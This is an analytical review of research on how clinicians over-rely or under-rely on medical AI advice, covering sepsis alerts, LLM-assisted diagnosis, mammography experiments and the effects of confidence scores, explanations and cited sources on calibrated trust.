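A hospital can learn about both the AI and its clinicians from its own silent trial, which records the AI's advice without showing it to clinicians, along with the decisions they make. The hospital can compare the two to count the patients whom only the AI would have caught. That number limits how much good the tool could do, even if everyone used it perfectly. The limit can be low. In the Michigan data on the first version of Epic's sepsis model, the model flagged 183 patients whom clinicians did not treat in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Perfect reliance on the alerts could have brought timely antibiotics to at most 183 more patients, and this may or may not have improved their outcomes.

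To learn how clinicians respond to the AI's advice, which a silent trial can't show, the hospital can have them judge a set of past local cases before and after seeing the AI's answer. The AI's error rate in the set needs to be about the same as in practice. The set will therefore contain few errors, so many clinicians have to take part, and the results will describe the group better than they describe any individual.

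After launch, the hospital can check whether clinicians rely on the tool more where it is more reliable, and repeat the check as the tool and the patients change. Suppose a sepsis alert is right 25% of the time in the emergency department and 8% of the time in intensive care. If staff reassess the patient after 60% of alerts in both places, they are not adjusting to the difference. If they respond more often in the emergency department, they may have learned that alerts are more reliable there, or the department may have more people free to respond.

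## Recognising over-reliance and under-reliance

An override rate or a reliance ratio can show a hospital that its clinicians follow too much wrong advice or reject too much right advice. To fix this, the hospital also needs to know the cause. A physician may adopt a wrong diagnosis from an LLM, a nurse may close a correct sepsis alert without reading it, and a radiologist may relax because the software has marked nothing. They have different reasons, and an observer would notice each behaviour in a different way.

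### Following wrong advice

The usual explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, in which people use a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. A physician normally reads the chart, thinks of several diagnoses and looks for findings that rule some of them out. If an AI's diagnosis is already on the screen, the physician may look only for findings that fit it, and stop once there are enough.

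In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to be offered the original recommendations and the other half to be offered a version with errors planted in three of the six.

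The physicians who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Both groups received sound advice for three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

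*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group. Such a group might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless.

### Is it automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who receives a mistaken referral letter will also make more mistakes, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial is open to this objection because its registered plan, set out in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. Any harm from wrong advice would therefore count as automation bias.

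The comparison group received good advice for all six cases, so the trial also can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from good advice and how much from the planted errors. If physicians without advice would have scored 75%, good advice raised one group's score by about ten points, and the planted errors lowered the other's by less than two. If they would have scored 85%, the errors would account for nearly all of the difference.

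Adding two more groups of physicians would settle most of this. All the physicians would work on the same cases, and the wrong advice would be worded the same way each time.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice labelled as an AI's, against no advice | Wrong advice does harm beyond the loss of good advice |
| Wrong advice labelled as an AI's, against the same advice labelled as a specialist's | Physicians treat a machine's advice differently |

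Researchers could also record which test results and references each physician opens. If physicians who see the advice labelled as an AI's open fewer of them than physicians who see it labelled as a specialist's, the AI's answer has replaced some of their own search, which is called "automation bias".

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that made the second comparison by attributing the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. It reports that physicians' diagnoses suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the cause, but it doesn't reduce the harm to patients. One faulty model can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals, misleading far more people than a mistaken colleague would. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because if physicians accept wrong advice from anyone, a course on how LLMs fail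 may help less than a habit of checking all advice against the chart.

### The mammography experiments

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to classify breast findings and decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

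When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so between 20% and 46% of the time, depending on their experience. But they never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions they would have misjudged anyway. They also knew that their answers wouldn't harm any patients.

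A later experiment in Milan, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, comes closer to isolating the effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%). The second result is stronger evidence of over-reliance, because the radiologists had already found the right answer.

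Both experiments show that AI errors can mislead radiologists. But they included far more errors than a good product would make, so their percentages are a poor estimate of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

Over-reliance can also occur when AI improves accuracy overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measured the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays before and after they received AI feedback. Correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6. If students reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times in ten, their accuracy would rise by nearly 11 points overall. A hospital could reasonably want such a tool but would still have to protect patients from its errors.

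### When over-reliance is likely and how to notice it

MedPath's copy of the registration for Qazi and colleagues' trial lists time pressure, fatigue, financial incentives for speed and difficult cases as conditions that make automation bias worse. These are plausible, but the trial did not vary any of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers another hypothesis, that automation bias is worse when the advice is hard to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

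The most specific sign of over-reliance is a clinician giving the same wrong answer as the AI when the chart contains evidence against it. One such error proves little, since a hard case can mislead both of them independently. If these shared errors are much more common when clinicians see the advice than when they don't, the advice is the likely cause. A reviewer can also ask clinicians to explain their decisions. A clinician whose only reason for a decision is that the AI recommended it has probably not weighed the evidence.

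Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, thinks radiologists should learn to notice when they are reading faster. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he observes that people can't feel automation bias the way they can feel fatigue. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. The most experienced readers also sped up, but with no measurable loss of accuracy. Faster reading is therefore a reason to check a radiologist's accuracy, but isn't a failure in itself.

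### Rejecting right advice

Frequent false alarms are the best-known cause of under-reliance. *MDEF-AI* describes alert fatigue as desensitisation after repeated exposure to alerts, especially ones of little value. A desensitised nurse no longer considers whether a particular alert might be right, while a nurse with well-founded scepticism glances at the patient's details and dismisses only the alerts that look wrong.

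Alerts can also be correct and still useless, because they repeat what clinicians already know. The University of Michigan's test of the first Epic sepsis model illustrates the difference. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations:

| Alert | Hospitalisations | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient did not have sepsis | 6,128 | 88% |
| Patient had sepsis and got timely antibiotics | 660 | 9% |
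| Patient had sepsis and did not get timely antibiotics | 183 | 3% |

If checking an alert takes five minutes, staff would spend more than three hours for each patient whom they could have treated sooner.

False and redundant alerts need different remedies. Staff who see many false alerts learn that the model is inaccurate. If many alerts are redundant, they may still consider the model accurate but learn that reading its alerts changes nothing. Greater accuracy alone might not get staff to pay attention again, because even if Epic had removed every false alarm, 78% of the remaining alerts would have concerned patients who got timely antibiotics anyway.

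One memorable error can have a similar effect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes availability bias, in which radiologists give too much weight to cases they recall easily and too little to how common a disease is. Similarly, a radiologist may remember the cancer an AI tool missed and forget the many scans on which it was right. Clinicians will often see an error early on, even with a good tool. If the tool is right 95% of the time and a clinician uses it 20 times in the first month, there is a 64% chance of seeing at least one error.

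Radiologists, like the clinicians at Emory, may carry over distrust from older products. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) reports a senior radiologist's comment that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier computer-aided detection software.

Clinicians can also reject good advice because they have already made up their minds. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), calls rejecting an algorithm's information "algorithmic aversion" and describes it as the opposite of automation bias. Physicians may have done this in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median scores were 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without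 it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone (*Augmentation or erosion?*).

The gap between 76% and 92% may reflect poor prompting as well as under-reliance. Physicians who asked GPT-4 poor questions may have got worse answers than the researchers did, and they could not have rejected good advice they never received. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as explanations, but did not measure any of them. With a record of each conversation, researchers could count how often GPT-4 had given the right diagnosis when the physician chose another.

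Experiments designed to study over-reliance can also reveal under-reliance. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists chose a different category from the one the AI suggested about one time in five, even when the suggestion was correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents were given written reports of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Even when the estimate was right, early-stage residents chose the wrong management 23% of the time.

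The same experiment shows how easily researchers can overstate under-reliance. For malignant cases with a correct AI estimate, early-stage residents recommended the right management 92% of the time but gave a correct BI-RADS category only 44% of the time. By the second measure, they rejected the advice more often than they followed it, yet most of these patients would still have received the right care. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues think the residents may simply have lacked skill in using the scale.

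One sign of alert fatigue is that staff close alerts within seconds without opening the chart, whatever the patient's score. Another is that they respond to fewer alerts after a run of false ones. After a memorable error, use would instead fall suddenly in one team while the tool's accuracy stayed the same. Neither pattern proves under-reliance, because staff may be rejecting bad advice. A hospital can find out by reviewing its records of dismissed alerts and counting the patients who had the condition and were not yet receiving treatment.

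### Treating silence as reassurance

When no alert appears, a clinician may conclude that the patient is safe. The lack of an alert can justify some reassurance, but how much depends on the tool's sensitivity. At Michigan, sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalisations and in 5.4% of those the model did not flag, so the lack of an alert was only slightly reassuring. A physician who believed that the model caught 80% of cases, when it actually caught 33%, would have estimated an unflagged patient's risk at 1.7%, less than a third of the true figure.

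In *MDEF-AI*, George Karraz and Anas Shahin call this tendency "AI Omission Trust", which they define as treating the absence of an alert, or a low-risk score, as positive evidence of safety, regardless of how often the system misses cases. They expect it to be strongest when a busy clinician trusts the system, because the lack of an alert then becomes a reason to stop looking. They also expect it to grow as the tool builds a good record, since clinicians who learn to take its alerts seriously will also find the lack of an alert more convincing. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data of their own.

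Much of the idea behind AI Omission Trust appeared in aviation research in the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two errors that people make with automated aids. In a commission error, a pilot follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. Mosier and Skitka regarded both as results of automation bias. Karraz and Shahin use that term only for cases where the aid makes a recommendation, which makes AI Omission Trust look newer than it is.

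A pilot can make an omission error by no longer watching the instruments, or by seeing an odd reading and deciding that it can't matter because no warning has sounded. AI Omission Trust is a proposed explanation for omission errors that matches the second pilot's reasoning. Researchers could test for it by tracking where clinicians look and then asking them how likely disease is. This would help distinguish clinicians who look straight at a tumour and still call the scan normal from those who never looked there.

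In an eye-tracking experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later. The AI failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI but only 39% with it.

The readers' eyes settled on these images slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. But a 6% fall is small compared with the loss of almost half the detections. Either the readers looked in the wrong places, which the average rate wouldn't show, or they saw the cancers and judged them harmless.

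The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone the second time. In another 14 cases, the AI had wrongly marked a healthy breast, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with AI, compared with 21% without it. That reluctance would produce both changes. Every reader worked without AI first, and no group read the images twice without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

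Other studies make it plausible that clinicians do relax. Several of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking less at unmarked areas is efficient when the marks are right, but it raises the risk of missing a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

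A closer look at a mammogram that AI rated as low risk would not always reveal a cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) examined 46 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. An AI model rated 19 of the earlier mammograms as low risk. Radiologists who knew about the cancers reviewed these 19 and classified 12 as true negatives. The other seven showed at least some sign of cancer, so false reassurance could have made a difference only for those.

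Karraz and Shahin go too far in arguing that harm from an AI's failure to raise an alert leaves no trace of the AI in the record, and that requiring clinicians to judge first can't prevent it because there is no recommendation to prompt them. Software that scores every patient can store low scores as well as high ones, so a hospital can look up the score of every patient whose diagnosis was missed. Radiologists can also record their own reading of every image before they see the AI's output, whether or not it has marked anything. The argument works better on a ward, where a patient without an alert may never come to the physician's attention.

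Over-reliance on the absence of an alert can show up as a change in how staff treat unflagged patients. If nurses check these patients' vital signs less often than they checked similar patients before they had the tool, they are probably taking the lack of an alert as reassurance. Late diagnoses would then become more common among unflagged patients, even if the overall number of late diagnoses fell.

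### Does experience protect clinicians?

The experiments disagree about how much protection experience gives.

| Experiment | What the AI got wrong | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | BI-RADS category | 20% correct (80% with right advice) | 46% correct (82% with right advice) |
| Milan experiment, in AuntMinnieEurope | Category, by one step | Followed wrong advice in 42% of readings | Followed it in 30% |
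| Kim and colleagues | Marked an aneurysm that wasn't there | Confident it was absent: 63% without AI, 23% with it | 63% both times |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Risk of cancer, by 33 to 80 points | Correct management: 77% with right advice, 45% with wrong | 91% and 89% |
| Taib and colleagues | Failed to mark a cancer | No comparison | Found 71% without AI, 39% with it |

Incorrect AI advice misled the most experienced readers less in every available comparison, but their advantage ranged from modest to almost complete protection. The size of the AI's error may explain part of this variation. An estimate that is wrong by 33 points or more should look absurd to a resident who has completed a breast imaging rotation, while a category that is off by one step could look like a difference of opinion.

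The reader also needs something to check. Most of the false aneurysm marks were on looping vessels or harmless widenings where a branch begins, which an experienced neuroradiologist has seen many times. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check, so the reader can apply that experience only after finding the cancer unaided. This could explain why Taib and colleagues' readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, did so badly on missed cancers but coped well with false marks. The experiment had no novice group, though, so it can't show whether experience reduced the effect.

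The groups were also small. Only five of the 27 radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were very experienced, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Kim and colleagues had three readers at each level of experience. The Milan experiment had two, so its difference between 42% and 30% amounts to seven readings. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had ten residents in each group, but the "advanced" ones were still in training.

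Evidence from other fields is also unsettled. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) and concluded that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than novices do, though the results were inconsistent.

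Keeping AI away from junior staff could protect them from its errors but also deny them its benefits. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the inexperienced readers were the most easily misled by false marks, but their sensitivity also rose from 69% to 100% with AI. The most experienced readers' sensitivity rose from 94% to 97%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it contradicts an impression they have already formed.

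Long practice in medicine makes clinicians better at spotting errors, but long use of a particular AI tool could make them less watchful. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Taib and colleagues' readers knew mammography well but had little experience with AI, so their results can't show what happens after years of working with a tool that is nearly always right.

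## Presenting advice so that clinicians can judge it

Skilled clinicians can catch an AI's mistakes only if they have something to check its advice against. Developers therefore add information to the recommendation, such as an accuracy figure, a heatmap, a paragraph of reasons or a link to a guideline. This information improves calibration only if it makes clinicians follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. It may instead make them follow the AI more often whatever it recommends.

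Average results can hide the difference. Suppose clinicians accept 60% of a tool's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, and a new display raises these figures to 80% and 60%. If the tool is right nine times in ten, clinicians now respond correctly to 76% of its recommendations instead of 60%. A trial that reported only this total would look like a success, even though clinicians now catch 40% of the tool's errors instead of 60%.

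A display can help clinicians tell right advice from wrong only if it tends to look different in the two cases. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every kind of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them judge whether the advice is right.

### Overall accuracy

The simplest addition is a sentence such as "This tool is right 85% of the time". It can give new users a sensible starting level of trust. But the sentence is the same for every patient, so it doesn't help clinicians decide which recommendations to reject.

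*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney and three co-authors, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions. The article draws lessons for physicians, but its abstract identifies the 272 people only as "participants", so the result is not direct evidence about clinicians.

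More detail about how developers tested a model may not help either. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with results from a simulated clinical trial and a machine learning model. The physicians considered the model more reliable after viewing information about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed.

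### Confidence in the case at hand

A confidence score, such as "melanoma, 92%", varies from patient to patient. It is useful if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and if the percentages match how often the AI is right.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a display of this kind with three others in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in its final version in August 2026. One group saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, while the other groups saw a heatmap, similar images or written reasons. In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public classified photographs of skin as melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them.

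| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they simply made people follow the AI more. Written reasons helped most overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the plain confidence display would do better than written reasons once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. No group saw the diagnosis alone, so the experiment doesn't show what the confidence score contributed.

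### A warning from other models

A confidence score is least useful when it is high and the AI is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), whose earlier trial tested the effect of planted errors, tried a warning that came from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

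The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations either alone or with a two-part cue. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The second part gave a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for the specific case, both derived from the mean of three LLMs from different model families.

Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is better evidence than a rise in trust would be, because half the cases came with wrong advice and blindly following the AI would have lowered the score. But the abstract reports only one average for all six cases. If the cue made no difference when the advice was sound, it raised scores on the three cases with wrong advice by about 15 points. If it made physicians doubt some sound advice, the gain on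 those three cases was larger. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, although the experiment with 272 participants suggests that the figure alone would have done little.

These errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to catch, because the researchers planted them rather than collecting errors ChatGPT made on hard cases. If one LLM gets a rare disease wrong, three others trained on much the same text may get it wrong too, and the light would then be green. An average can also hide a useful disagreement, since ratings of 90, 90 and 30 have the same mean as three ratings of 70.

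The physicians also knew more than most about LLMs. According to a summary of the trial's registration, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, they had to have at least ten hours of structured training. The trial therefore didn't test whether untrained physicians would heed the light.

### Past performance on similar cases

In the experiment with 272 participants, information about how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. A hospital might tell physicians, "In 40 earlier patients like this one, the tool was right 22 times." A physician who sees this next to a confidence score of 90% has good reason to re-examine the case.

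The participants made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system any better. Wang and co-authors think this suggests that people learn calibration through exposure rather than explanation. The result also means a hospital shouldn't choose a display by asking staff which one helped them understand the AI.

Of all the displays, this one comes closest to what calibrated trust requires, because it varies with the case and relies on known outcomes rather than the AI's own confidence estimate. But it is hard to decide which patients count as similar. If a hospital defines similarity narrowly, it may find only 20 past cases. If the tool was right in 12 of them, its true reliability for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A broader definition gives a more precise figure but may mix patients for whom the tool works well with patients for whom it doesn't.

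The display can also mislead clinicians if the hospital measures similarity using the AI's own internal representation of patients. A patient the AI has misjudged may then be grouped with the patients it mistook them for, and the display would show an excellent record and reinforce the mistake. Updating the model also makes the record out of date, so the hospital would have to run the past cases through the new version.

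### Highlighted features and example images

A heatmap can expose some errors, such as when the AI has responded to a pen mark on the skin beside a mole. But a heatmap centred on the mole doesn't help clinicians tell whether the diagnosis is right. Among Xu and colleagues' lay participants, the heatmap increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice by less than one point compared with the confidence display.

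For a risk score, the equivalent is a list of the entries in the record that raised or lowered it. SHAP, a common method for producing such lists, assigns each entry a share of the prediction. The list could help a physician notice that a high sepsis score depends on a mistyped temperature. But many clinicians find raw SHAP charts hard to read. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of 63 surgeons and physicians who had to prescribe blood products before operations. Explanations in a clinician-friendly format scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than the raw charts. Hospitals that show explanations therefore have a reason to prefer the friendlier format, but these scores don't establish that clinicians rejected more bad predictions.

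Other results have the same gap. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its advice with text and highlighted regions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows a patient's risk over time, the factors behind that risk and a recommendation written by an LLM. The 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians who used it felt more confident and less mentally burdened, but were about as accurate as without it.

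More confidence with the same accuracy isn't an improvement in itself, because clinicians may also become more confident in wrong decisions. More encouragingly, Zhu and colleagues found that senior clinicians used the system to challenge the AI by examining the data behind its prediction. Junior clinicians interacted with it less and used it mainly to organise their own analysis. An interactive list of risk factors may therefore suit clinicians who already know which factors should matter.

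Example images let clinicians compare the patient with earlier patients. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, all the examples had the diagnosis the AI had just given. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the viewer saw real melanomas that resembled it, but none of the harmless moles that might have looked just as similar. Also showing the most similar examples of the rival diagnosis would make the comparison fairer, though researchers would still have to test whether it helps.

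Some models make predictions by comparing parts of a new image with typical examples learned in training. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such models in medical imaging, found only one study that tested their explanations with clinicians. In that study, Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations did not significantly reduce the error further, and some clinicians did worse with them. The explanations made clinicians more confident but did not significantly change their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

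### Written reasons

Written reasons are easier to read than a heatmap, and a clinician can check each one against the patient. They would help most if it were hard for an AI to write good reasons for a wrong answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, one AI made the diagnosis and a second, the LLM GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. The LLM therefore wrote reasons supporting the diagnosis whether or not it was right.

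One image showed an abnormal but harmless mole that the first AI had called melanoma. The LLM's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a recognised sign of melanoma but can also occur in harmless abnormal moles. Xu and colleagues report that the LLM cited ambiguous signs like this as support for the diagnosis and rarely invented signs. Lay readers are unlikely to notice that the signs are ambiguous.

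Physicians seemed to respond differently. In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of many skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy with any of the four displays. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, lead author Orson Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know.

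This explanation is plausible, but the physicians' low starting accuracy makes the evidence for it weak. Each physician received wrong advice in about two or three cases. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, all 153 physicians together started with only about 44 right answers that wrong advice could change, spread across four displays. A physician could also switch from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis, which would not change accuracy. To measure how well physicians resist bad advice, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

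Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students, and more of them were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. But this label partly reflects how hard people found the task. A physician with an accuracy of 11.5% who ignored all the wrong advice would still have about a 74% chance of getting every case with wrong advice wrong, and so of appearing deferential.

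Written reasons may have helped the physicians recognise which of their own answers to doubt. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. But written reasons gave them the smallest gain in accuracy, 17.7 points against 25.8 for the plain confidence display, although a difference of this size could be due to chance. Physicians also deferred more when they saw written reasons before making their own diagnosis.

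In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) support the point about beginners in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. With misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

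The format of the text can also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which step-by-step reasoning gave radiologists the best diagnostic performance and led them to rely on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One possible reason is that radiologists can compare each step with the image, while a list looks thorough but gives them little to check. This is one of the few results suggesting that a type of explanation improved clinicians' judgement of the advice, not just their opinion of it.

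### Claims linked to sources

A link to a guideline or journal article gives the clinician evidence from outside the AI, and can expose an error if the source doesn't support the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used an LLM system called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites passages from them in its answer.

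Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. On questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one source supportive, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But these figures imply that most of the raters also found a supportive source for about 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers to those questions.

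Chanda and colleagues then calculated the two reliance ratios separately for answers with and without apparent support.

| The physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians trusted CORA's advice more when it appeared to be supported, whether the advice was right or wrong. They were 43 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer, but also 57 points more likely to give up their own right answer for a wrong one.

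The difference may not be entirely due to the sources. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately. No group saw CORA's answers without links, so the experiment can't show whether links are better than none. Physicians also had to rate every source, while a busy clinician may notice a link and never open it.

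The physicians lost more right answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it wrongly, although the study's title emphasises false reliance. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one 17 times. The published counts imply that CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the cases, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. A general warning to distrust citations could therefore have made their results worse.

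### Checking an answer fact by fact

When a link is attached to a whole paragraph, the clinician has to work out which claims it supports. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a program that splits an LLM's answer into the smallest claims that make sense on their own, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". For each claim, the program retrieves passages from medical guidelines, and an LLM judges the claim true or false. The program rewrites false claims, checks them again up to three times, and then rewrites the answer. The clinician can trace each claim to a guideline passage.

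In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians evaluating cancer treatment recommendations. Fact-by-fact checking increased the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect size was 0.94 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average rating with fact-checking would be higher than about 83% of the ratings without it. Conventional ways of making the AI more transparent had effects of 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations.

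The abstract reports only trust. It doesn't mention wrong recommendations and gives no results on whether clinicians accepted better advice or made better decisions. Vladika and colleagues also cite the trial only as evidence of higher trust. The large effect therefore doesn't show that fact-checking improves calibration. Trust ratings are also imperfect predictors of behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* reports that in the study of 223 dermatologists mentioned earlier, reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance.

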